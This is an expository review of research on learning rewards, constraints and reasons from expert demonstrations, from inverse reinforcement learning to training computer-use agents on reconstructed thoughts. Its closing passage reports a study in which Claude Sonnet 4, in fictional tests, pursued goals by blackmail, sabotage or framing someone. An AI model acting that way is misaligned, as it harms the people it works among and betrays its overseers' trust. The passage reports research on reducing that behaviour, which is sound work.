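When demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to rearrange, it makes sense to choose where to watch the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment should add the most information. In a test with 100 simulated mazes, a version that skipped the first stage did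 as well after 20 demonstrations as simply cycling through the mazes did after 100. It often picked mazes with no solution. When walls block every goal but leave room to move, the expert wanders at random, and the learner can infer that no ordinary cell is better than any other.

Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 environments the learner had not seen. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. In the first set of ten training environments, all pairs differed to a similar degree, while in the second, some were much alike and others were not.

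| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The bottom two rows are some evidence against the idea that a reward function carries over better than a policy. With demonstrations from a single environment, inverse reinforcement learning did worse in new environments than cloning did. Its advantage in other cases came from the variety of the demonstrations.

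Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments will not reduce it. The courier's school penalty stays in this second part as long as A is open. The experts in the study were simulated, their noise level was known, and the tasks were small, so nobody yet knows how much of the saving would remain with human experts.

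Additional experts can help even when they are not very good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assign each demonstrator a level of suboptimality, meaning how far short of the best possible result they may fall, and keep only the reward functions consistent with everyone's level. For example, a second courier might never do more than 10 minutes worse than the best route, counting any penalty, and sometimes take B when A is open. Then B takes at most 20 minutes, including the school penalty, so the penalty is at most 5 minutes. This rules out the 60-minute penalty, which the excellent courier's trips could not do, however many we observed. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of possible rewards never grows as demonstrators join, and they give an exact condition for when a new one shrinks it.

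That inference depends on the 10-minute figure being accurate, though, and on the two couriers having the same objective. If the second courier doesn't care about the school, the learner has attributed one person's indifference to both. Combining demonstrations with another kind of data, such as comparisons between routes, can also reduce the ambiguity.

### Separating goals from mistakes

So far the learner has known how the expert turns an objective into actions, whether perfectly or with a known amount of noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. The learner knows the policy $\pi$ and has to find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

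Every reward function belongs to some such pair, since there is always a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person wants only to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and fails every time.

Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward in any sensible explanation gives another explanation of the same behaviour. Define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the flipped pair also produces $\pi$. The courier's behaviour could come from wanting to save time and being good at it, or from wanting to waste time and being very bad at it.

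Observing behaviour in more environments does not solve this problem, which makes it worse than the earlier ones. If route A is closed, the hopeless time-waster takes the quickest remaining route, just as an efficient courier would. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy a learner adopts could have regret (the shortfall from the best achievable total reward) at least half as large as the worst possible.

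Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would favour the three odd pairs over a sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The odd pairs need little more than a program for $\pi$ itself, so they are close to the shortest possible. They say a sensible pair needs a longer program because it must also specify the size of every bias. For instance, the amount people will pay for goods shifts after they think of an irrelevant number, and a sensible pair has to include why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine.

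This last step is the weakest, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. If the mechanism that produces a person's behaviour really consists of goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, describing that mechanism may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, even if the description is long. The argument would also count against preferring simple laws in physics, since one could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet physicists still prefer simple laws. But physicists can test their laws by prediction, while all of these pairs of goals and ways of pursuing them predict the same behaviour.

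The objection does not rule out the sign flip in any case. Two minus signs add only a few symbols to a program, so a preference for short programs would count against the flipped pair by some fixed factor, and observing more behaviour would not increase that factor. This is weak evidence for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that do not come from observing behaviour. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

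Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much two modest assumptions help a learner infer what a person wants. One is that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the flipped pair. The other is that the learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks, so it can study their biases there and correct for them elsewhere. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner with the wrong theory of the student's biases might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

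In a 2019 study, researchers trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned in small navigation tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this reduced performance far more than learning the bias improved it. The result is better evidence about the planning networks of 2019 than about the principle of learning biases.

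The assumption of near-optimality is easier to defend for experts than for people in general, because there is often separate evidence that experts do their job well. If a courier's parcels arrive on time, for example, we can rule out that the courier is trying to be late. But this evidence helps much less with the details. Suppose that A closes and the courier takes C. The courier may want to avoid the school, or may care only about minutes and wrongly believe that B takes 25. That mistake would add only 3 minutes to the trip, which is still consistent with being a good courier. Assuming near-optimality therefore doesn't decide between the two explanations, but asking the courier how long B takes probably would.

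## Limits and priorities that experts keep without showing them

A courier who takes C when A is closed knowingly gives up three minutes to avoid the school, so avoiding it must be worth at least that much to the courier. While A was open, avoiding the school took no extra time, because A was the fastest route and already avoided it.

An expert's behaviour shows a limit only when the expert has to give something up to keep it, and the limit may matter more to them than what they give up. Many limits rarely require giving anything up, such as a nurse's rule of getting a colleague's check on a ward where a colleague is always available.

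### Limits with slack

Engineers call such a limit a constraint and write it as $c(s_t,a_t) \leq 0$ at every step $t$. For a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, $c$ could be the van's speed minus 50. In traffic moving at 30, $c$ is −20 and the constraint has slack.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer constraints with the help of a standard condition that optimal behaviour satisfies:

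$$\lambda_t \, c(s_t,a_t) = 0, \qquad \lambda_t \geq 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda_t$ is the rate at which the expert's total reward would rise if the constraint were loosened slightly at that step. When the constraint has slack, $c$ is not zero, so $\lambda_t$ must be zero. For example, a higher speed limit would not help a van stuck in traffic, and the van's speed there is no evidence of what the limit is. On an empty road, the van travels at exactly the limit of 50, so $\lambda_t$ can be positive. Even then, $\lambda_t$ measures what the driver would gain by going a little faster, not how bad the driver thinks it would be to break the limit.

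### Inferring a constraint from options the expert passed up

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that if an expert does as well as the rules allow, any better path must break a rule the learner doesn't know about. Suppose route B is better than route C and follows Mill Lane, School Road and Station Street. If the courier takes C, at least one of those streets must be off limits. If the courier uses Mill Lane and Station Street on other deliveries, School Road must be the forbidden one. The algorithm does the same on a grid. It samples paths better than the demonstrated ones and looks for a set of forbidden cells that every sampled path crosses and no demonstration does.

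Experts are not perfectly efficient, so Chou and colleagues also allow demonstrations that are worse than the best possible by up to a fixed fraction. But a courier who may be up to 20 per cent slower than necessary could take 18 minutes even if the 15-minute route were allowed, so we can't infer anything about the school from the trip on C. The method can detect a limit only if keeping it makes the expert's performance worse than ordinary carelessness could.

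Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilities instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a known reward function, such as minus one point per minute, and a model of the task without the unknown constraints.
2. Apply noisy rationality to whole paths. The predicted probability of a path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$.
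3. List candidate constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. Discard any that a demonstration breaks.
4. For each remaining candidate, add up the predicted probability of the paths it would rule out, and adopt the candidate with the highest total.
5. Recompute the predictions and repeat until another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

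Ruling out popular paths makes the remaining ones more probable, so the fourth step finds the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. The table applies this step to the courier with A closed and adds a 30-minute route, D, which the courier also has a firm rule against using.

| Route | Minutes | Predicted share of trips | Predicted share if B is off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 95.3% | 0% |
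| C | 18 | 4.7% | almost 100% |
| D | 30 | 0.00003% | 0.0006% |

Ruling out B makes each recorded trip on C about 21 times as likely, so a few trips are strong evidence of a rule against B. Ruling out D makes each trip more likely by less than one part in 100,000, so the method would practically never find a rule against D. Scobee and Sastry report a similar result from a test on a simulated grid. The algorithm missed one of the true constraints, which forbade a diagonal move away from the goal, because hardly anyone would have made that move anyway.

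Without a stopping rule, the method would forbid too much. Ruling out something that no demonstration contains never makes the demonstrations less likely, so forbidding everything the expert didn't do gets the best score. Adding constraints one at a time and stopping early reduces this problem, but the engineer has to choose when to stop. On the simulated grid, the method inferred more false constraints with a looser stopping rule and fewer with more demonstrations.

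Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward function from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, then divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but enough that people would be unlikely to walk through the rest. It also marked three empty squares. The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so one careless trip past the school would keep it from finding the courier's limit.

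### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions change them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network that scores each state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). A learner practises in a simulator, earning as much of the known reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network marks as forbidden. Training then lowers the network's scores for things the learner does but the expert doesn't. The two steps alternate, and a penalty discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

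In one example, a lion sits on the shorter of two bridges, but the simulator doesn't include the lion. An expert who takes the longer bridge gives up reward, so the learner can infer that it should avoid the shorter one, without knowing why.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards was easier, but a hidden constraint forbade going far in that direction. The learner matched the expert's reward, and the learned constraint also worked for a simpler robot and for the same robot with two legs disabled. A rival method based on imitation did equally well on the original robot. On the other two robots, it earned less than learners trained with no constraint, probably because it forbade too much.

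All these methods assume that someone knows the reward function, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). This assumption is hard to meet. If the courier dislikes steep hills but the engineer's reward function counts only minutes, the algorithm may conclude that hills are forbidden.

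Demonstrations of varied tasks help distinguish what an expert must not do from what the expert had no reason to do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, used a simulated maze in which a robot could walk through walls but broke a constraint by doing so. A network trained on demonstrations of one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. When trained on all ten, the network recovered approximately the real walls. Training ten separate networks and combining their answers did not work.

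Kim and colleagues also give a condition for recovering a constraint exactly. There must be as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action (400 for a task with 100 states and 4 actions), and each expert must give up some reward to keep the constraint. Kim and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic, and instead prove that a learner trained on enough tasks will be nearly as safe as the experts, on average, on new tasks of the same kind.

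### Recent methods and what they learn

A learner can't practise in a simulator if nobody can build one, and practising on real equipment means breaking limits to find them. The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues requires neither kind of practice. It learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, then uses this model to predict the results of small changes to the expert's actions. If a changed version would get more reward than the expert did, the algorithm treats it as breaking a constraint, since an optimal expert would otherwise have done it.

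In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.43, although it also received data from behaviour that may have been unsafe. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the new method's constraints broke the true ones 35 to 97 per cent less often than policies trained with ICSDICE. The new policies were still not safe, and one robot broke its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps. The method depends on a model that is least reliable away from the demonstrations, so a shortcut that works only in the model can become a false constraint. The method also searches only near the demonstrations, so it is unlikely to find limits the expert never came close to.

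*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes a learner that weighs the safety of each step against its reward, to avoid being either too cautious or too ready to take rewarding steps that may be unsafe.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods find the states from which failure has become inevitable, not the failures themselves. Suppose a loaded lorry needs 60 metres to stop from full speed. If it is travelling at that speed 40 metres from a wall, it has not crashed yet, but it can't avoid crashing. A competent driver would never be in that state, so the learner marks it as forbidden. This constraint is too strict for a car that can stop in 20 metres, and one learned from the car would be dangerously loose for the lorry. Learned constraints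 may therefore carry over poorly to new equipment, despite the success with the disabled robot.

Engineers can also set tasks in which an expert could do better by breaking a limit. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses the start and finish of each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraints. For the courier, this would mean assigning deliveries whose quickest route passes the school.

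### Staying safe when the rewards are unknown

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take a different approach that does not require knowing what each expert wanted. They describe each expert's policy by its average feature totals and assume that every constraint is a cap on a weighted sum of these totals.

Suppose one courier averages 10 kilometres a day on residential streets and 4 hours of driving, while another averages 2 kilometres and 8 hours. If both respect the depot's unknown caps, so does anyone who averages 6 kilometres and 6 hours, because a weighted sum that is under the cap for both couriers is also under it for their average. In general, the learner may use any policy $\pi$ whose feature totals $f(\pi)$ are a mixture of the experts' totals:

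$$f(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \, f(\pi_i), \qquad w_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

This works even if the caps never leave the couriers worse off, but it does not identify the caps. The method rules out 10 kilometres with 8 hours, which seems sensible, but also 1 kilometre with 3 hours, because the depot might have set a minimum. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

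They also explain why learning a penalty with inverse reinforcement learning is a poor substitute. A penalty of 5 minutes keeps a learner away from the school when passing it would save 3 minutes, but not when it would save 20. They prove that in some tasks no single penalty can explain the behaviour of two experts who share a constraint but have different rewards.

Lindner and colleagues used simulated demonstrators in a driving simulator to train learners on left and right turns at a junction, then tested them on going straight ahead. Learners based on inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. The researchers found that their own method was safe throughout, though it needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve a high reward. When it found no policy within the safe set, it stopped before the junction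 and received no reward.

Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The junction test partly answers this objection. The learner can go straight ahead after seeing only turns, because it mixes feature totals rather than actions. This freedom depends on fairly coarse features, which can hide unsafe combinations. Suppose a van may carry a heavy load slowly or a light load fast, but never a heavy load fast. A learner that alternates between heavy loads at high speed and light loads at low speed has the same average load and average speed as a driver who alternates between the two safe combinations. If load and speed are the only features, the method would accept this learner. The safety guarantee doesn't apply here, because the true constraint depends on the combination of load and speed, not on a weighted sum of them.

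*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) aims to infer both the constraints that experts share and each expert's own preferences from unlabeled demonstrations.

### Reading preferences from the surroundings

People's surroundings can also contain evidence of their limits. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, 2019) imagine a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to mention it. But she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

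The algorithm considers every past that could have led to the room as the robot finds it, and adds up their probabilities under each candidate reward function $R$:

$$P(s_0 \mid R) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid R)$$

Here $s_0$ is the room's present state. If a careless person would break the vase on half of all crossings, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten crossings, so an intact vase is strong evidence of care. In the simulation, the robot inferred a penalty for broken vases and walked around the vase.

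An intact vase is not evidence of Alice's preferences if it was never at risk. In another room, the vase stood far from Alice's usual path but directly on the robot's. The algorithm inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot broke it. When Shah and colleagues did not tell the algorithm where Alice had started, the robot avoided the vase, because Alice walked by it in some of the histories the algorithm now had to consider.

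The method assumes that the robot knows how its surroundings work and which features matter. It also infers that people want a condition only if they have helped to maintain it. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air, but the algorithm would not infer this because the oxygen isn't there as a result of their actions. Similarly, if a machine in a hospital physically prevents an overdose, the absence of overdoses is little evidence of the staff's own limits. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to simulated robots so complex that every possible past could not be listed, and reproduced particular skills from a single observed state.

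### Goals that experts leave unstated

Research on naturalistic decision-making includes cases of experts acting on limits and priorities without stating them. In *Sources of Power*, Klein describes a lieutenant who led a hose crew into a one-storey house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. They sprayed it twice, but it flared up again each time, and they stepped back to regroup. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong, couldn't say what, and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that the lieutenant hadn't known about.

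Klein traces the lieutenant's unease to a living room that was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and a fire that was too quiet. But the order to leave also reflects unstated goals. The lieutenant put the crew's lives before the house, and left a margin for error by ordering them out before anyone knew what the danger was. The priority changed within minutes from attacking the fire to getting out.

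Margins are the easiest of these goals for an algorithm to detect, because keeping something in reserve usually makes the work less efficient. A courier who always refuels at a quarter of a tank makes extra stops, and constraint inference could detect this habit from the recordings. A learner might even infer it from the fuel gauges of vans parked overnight. But the learner could easily mistake the margin for the limit. The real limit is running out of fuel, and the courier might let the tank go lower with a petrol station in sight. A learner that treats a quarter of a tank as a fixed constraint would turn back for fuel even when it was one street from the last customer.

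A duty to other people is harder to detect, because it often requires the same actions as the main task. At most fires, putting the fire out quickly also protects the crew, so recordings of a hundred ordinary fires may contain no evidence of which goal matters more. The basement fire does contain some, because if the reward function counts only damage to the house, leaving looks like a serious mistake unless some constraint explains it.

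Finding the right constraint is harder. The crew had been standing in that living room moments earlier, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would discard any rule against being there. Most of the methods above look for constraints that stay the same throughout a task. *ILCL* (2025) describes a method that learns constraints on the order and timing of events, and tests them in environments the learner has not seen. Such a method could express the rule "leave after two failed attempts", which fits the recording. But it could not find the better rule unless the recording included the heat and the quiet. If a kinked hose caused the first two attempts to fail at the next fire, a learner following the two-attempt rule would abandon a house it could have saved.

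## Reasons missing from records of actions

A recording of office work on a computer misses far fewer cues than a recording of a fire or a hospital ward, because most of what the worker responds to is on the screen. It still omits the worker's plan, rejected options and reason for each step.

Suppose an accountant saves a copy of a spreadsheet before changing it. The accountant may be guarding against mistakes, or an auditor may need the original figures in a separate file. The clicks are the same either way. If the program later starts keeping old versions automatically, the copies are no longer needed to guard against mistakes, but an auditor would still need the separate file. A learner that has only the clicks can't infer whether to keep making copies.

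### What the recordings contain

Engineers use these recordings to train computer-use agents, models that operate ordinary software from screenshots with the mouse and keyboard. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that records the screen and every input in the background on people's own computers. They collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

A raw recording can contain thousands of tiny events, so software merges them into steps such as a click or a typed sentence. It pairs each click with the screen as it was before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on a button would reveal the click's target. The software keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement. If a worker hovered over "Delete" and then chose "Archive", the record omits the hesitation and the hint it gave about the rejected option.

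*CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps more detail, with continuous video and the full path of the cursor for about 10,000 tasks in 87 applications. These recordings would show when an expert hesitated, but not why.

### Writing the thoughts afterwards

Current training pipelines use a language model to fill in the reasons. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the task, the earlier steps with the thoughts it had already written for those steps, the person's next action, and a screenshot with the click marked in red. They prompted it to recreate its own thought process, as if it had made the click. They then trained another model to produce both the thought and the action.

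The model that writes the thoughts knows the action, but the learner doesn't. If $x$ is the task, $h_t$ the history, $s_t$ the screen, $a_t$ the recorded action and $z_t$ the thought written for it, the learner minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \left[\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, h_t, s_t) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t, s_t, z_t)\right]$$

Training a model to predict both thoughts and actions is behaviour cloning with an extra term in the loss. The learner predicts the thought from the screen, then the action from the screen and the thought. If the thought is to save a copy next, the action is easy to predict, so most of the difficulty is in predicting the thought.

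Wang and colleagues also used the same language model to check each step. It compared the screens before and after the action to find errors and redundant steps. The learner did not train on steps that the model labeled wrong or redundant, but the thoughts for later steps could refer to the mistake and explain how to correct it. This is a sensible use of imperfect recordings, but a precaution looks redundant to anyone who doesn't know the reason for it, so the check could remove the accountant's copy from the training data.

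*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a similar process for long recordings of people using their own files and specialised software. The annotators did not explain every step, so a model reconstructed the reasons, and a filter removed any inconsistent with the screen or the action.

The reasoning annotations in Nayak and colleagues' collection can't be transcripts of what the expert was thinking. They average 497 words per step, which would take more than three minutes to say aloud at a typical rate of 150 words a minute. The collection has about 55 hours of video, so the average task took about 20 seconds.

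### Whether the added thoughts help

Wang and colleagues tested their agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks that software can check. The table gives three of their comparisons.

| Simpler training | Success | Fuller training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 4.4% | Full method, including thoughts | 18.5% |
| Short thoughts | 11.5% | Longer thoughts that check for errors | 15.3% |
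| Thoughts in one format | 13.1% | Thoughts in a mixture of formats | 18.5% |

The first row has the largest gap, but the full method also included other changes, such as more screenshots of earlier steps and a mixture of general training data. The second row better isolates the content of the thoughts, but its 3.8-point gap is about 14 tasks, and Wang and colleagues report that small differences in starting conditions can change whether an agent succeeds.

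When Wang and colleagues had an agent trained on the mixture of formats write only a short description of each action, it succeeded on 16.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 18.5 per cent when it wrote out thoughts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the thoughts rather than from writing them while working.

He and colleagues started with only 312 recordings, which two people made in a day. Training an agent on these recordings, with the people's thoughts reconstructed, raised its success rate on 141 Windows tasks from 14.9 to 17.2 per cent, a difference of about three tasks. The researchers then asked Claude for nine alternative decisions at every step the people had reached, each with its own thought. Training on the recordings and the alternatives together raised success to 36.0 per cent, slightly above Claude's own 32.6. Training on a similar number of complete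 attempts by Claude gave only 26.2 per cent. The human recordings were therefore useful mainly because they provided good situations in which to ask Claude what to do, and most of the reasons the agent learned were those Claude gave for its own choices.

*RoboTalk* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which a model was trained to coordinate several robots with and without written reasons alongside the commands. Success was almost the same on tasks in the training data, at 83 per cent with reasons and 82 without, but on new tasks it was 58 per cent with reasons and 45 without. Extra demonstrations of the training tasks kept improving performance on those tasks but did not reliably help on new ones.

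By August 2026, the agent in *Qwen-CUA* completed 86.2 per cent of tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld, compared with 45.0 per cent for Wang and colleagues' best agent. It is hard to say how much reconstructed thoughts contributed, because the agent also practised on tasks drawn from a set of about 40,000. During practice it wrote its own thoughts, and its reward depended only on the final state of the computer. This training reinforces thoughts that lead to success, whether or not they resemble the reasons of the people in the recordings.

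### Grouping actions under goals

A more modest way to add purpose to a recording is to label what each group of actions accomplishes. For example, seven clicks and keystrokes might become "select the title", "make it bold" and "set the font size". In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested whether such groups help an agent that receives a demonstration in its prompt. Their software grouped actions by fixed rules, such as starting a new group when the user moved to another part of the screen.

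Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 85 tasks in Google Slides, 43 with vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional", and 42 with precise ones. It tried each task three times in each condition and passed if it succeeded at least twice.

| Demonstration in the prompt | Vague tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 43 (76.7%) |
| Flat list of actions | 37 of 43 (86.0%) |
| Flat list with a type label on each action | 37 of 43 (86.0%) |
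| Actions grouped under subgoals | 39 of 43 (90.7%) |
| Groups with added conditions and parameters | 39 of 43 (90.7%) |

The agent passed 36 or 37 of the 42 precise tasks in every condition, so a demonstration apparently adds little when the task description already specifies what to do.

Six vague tasks changed from fail to pass with grouped demonstrations and none changed the other way, which is reasonably good evidence that grouped demonstrations beat no demonstration. The evidence that grouping beats a flat list is much weaker because it rests on two tasks, and both would favour grouping a quarter of the time even if the format made no difference. In one of them, the agent had to make a title and subtitle consistent. It succeeded without a demonstration but failed with the flat list, where it confused the steps for the title with those for the subtitle.

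The tests also accepted any reasonable result. An agent could pass the consistency task with any matching font size, even if the user had chosen a different one. The study therefore measured whether agents could follow a procedure, but not whether they learned the user's preferences from it.

*UI-Mate* (2026) describes a similar approach for long office tasks, where instructions tend to omit a user's templates, naming conventions and way of organising files. Software divides a recorded demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal and a test for completion. The agent follows these where they fit and replans where the screen differs. On 33 tasks, one demonstration raised the rate of full success from 17.2 to 35.4 per cent. Each demonstration was a successful attempt at the same task by a strong agent, so the improvement does not measure how well the method would transfer a person's habits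 to a different task. The baseline had no demonstration, so the comparison also does not isolate the effect of the subtasks.

In both studies, the labels describe immediate purposes that someone could infer from the actions. "Save a copy of the spreadsheet" is a helpful label for four clicks, but it omits the reason involving the auditor.

### What a reconstructed thought is evidence of

A model that writes a thought for a recorded action is inferring a cause from its effect. If it did this perfectly, it would follow Bayes' rule:

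$$P(z \mid s, a) \propto P(a \mid s, z)\,P(z \mid s)$$

The first factor is how likely the action would be if the person had reason $z$. The second is how common that reason is among people in the same situation. Someone might make a copy to guard against mistakes or to keep a file for the auditor. Both reasons lead to a copy, so the first factor is the same for both, and only the second can make one reason more probable than the other.

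Suppose nine in ten accountants who copy a spreadsheet are guarding against mistakes, and the rest are keeping a copy for an auditor. A model that always writes the most likely reason will never mention an auditor. A model that samples reasons in proportion to their probability will mention one for one copy in ten, but at random, regardless of which accountants actually have an auditor. Filtering out reasons that don't fit the screen and the action will not help, because both reasons fit.

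The reconstructed thought provides no information about that particular accountant beyond what is already in the task, the history, the screen and the action. It adds the language model's general knowledge of why people do such things. For routine steps, such as clicking "File" to find the "Save" command, the common reason is nearly always right, and a learner that lacks this knowledge will benefit from it. The knowledge is least reliable where an expert's reasons are unusual, which is where a recording of an expert should be most useful.

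Later parts of the recording would sometimes show why an action was taken. If the accountant emails the copy to an auditor an hour later, the purpose is obvious. But *Qwen-CUA* and He and colleagues give the model only the steps up to the action. This is sensible, since a thought that drew on later events could teach the learner to rely on information it won't have when it acts.

Better performance is therefore weak evidence that the thoughts are the expert's. He et al. examined 50 tasks that their agent completed and the original model did not, and found that the agent had mainly improved at planning and checking its own work. A capable language model can teach these general skills without knowing anything about the person in the recording.

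### Asking the expert during the work

The direct way to find out why the accountant made a copy is to ask. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ClearFairy*, built an assistant that does this for people who design web pages. It works inside the design program Figma while the designer talks through the work:

1. The assistant links what the designer says to the actions and the changing design, and divides the session into decisions.
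2. A language model rates the explanation for each decision as strong, weak or empty. A strong explanation refers to the situation, draws on earlier knowledge or compares alternatives.
3. If the explanation is weak or empty, the assistant places a question next to the relevant part of the design. The designer can answer when convenient.
4. After some answers, the assistant starts to suggest reasons based on the designer's earlier ones. The designer can accept a suggestion, add to it or reject it.

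Twelve professional designers each worked on two web pages, one with an assistant and one while only thinking aloud. With the assistant, 83.2 per cent of decisions had a strong explanation, compared with 13.9 per cent without it. The designers did not report a significantly higher workload with the assistant.

The same language model that chose when to ask questions also scored the explanations. In an earlier test it agreed with human raters about 80 per cent of the time, so its errors are unlikely to account for such a large difference. But the assistant wrote its questions to draw out the qualities that raise the score. The result is good evidence that designers gave fuller explanations, but little evidence about whether those explanations were true. People can give plausible reasons that did not cause their choice, like the shoppers who picked stockings. Some designers also said that the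 questions made them stop and reflect, so they may have worked out some of their reasons only when asked.

The designers' reactions to the suggested reasons offer a rare check on how accurately a model can reconstruct reasons. On average, they rejected 15 per cent of the suggestions, added to 24 per cent and accepted 61 per cent unchanged. The assistant had the same person's explanations of earlier decisions to work from, which the pipelines for computer-use agents lack. A model in those pipelines would probably be wrong more often, and nobody would be there to reject its mistakes. Even the 15 per cent may understate the assistant's errors, since it is easy to accept a reason that sounds right.

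Son and colleagues also tried using the explanations to predict what a designer would do next. A language model proposed three next steps: one with no information about the designer's earlier decisions, one based on those decisions alone, and one based on both the decisions and the clarified reasons. From each of five such sets, each designer picked the step they would most likely take.

| Information given to the model | Average times chosen, out of 5 |
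|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Earlier decisions | 0.67 |
| Earlier decisions and reasons | 3.33 |

Knowing the decisions without the reasons gave no advantage. This is the most direct evidence here that an expert's own reasons can contain something useful that their actions do not. However, each proposal included a reason as well as an action, and some designers rejected a proposal because its reason seemed inadequate, so they may have preferred the third option partly because it sounded like them. The test also put the reasons in a prompt, and training on them might work differently.

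The main obstacle to recording reasons is the work it takes. Wang and colleagues' collection contains about 420,000 recorded steps, while Son and colleagues released 417 explained decisions. Son and colleagues suggest that a later version could watch silently and ask only when the reason is unclear. It would not need to ask why the accountant clicked "File", for example. The best questions for training a learner would probably be about steps where the plausible reasons lead to different actions later, as with the accountant's copy.

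### Examples with and without stated reasons

Experiments on language models are a better test of what reasons add, because the developers know what they want the model to learn. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 per cent of tests.

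Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its choice in terms of its ethics and values, which reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. These explanations were part of the reply to the user, not hidden reasoning.

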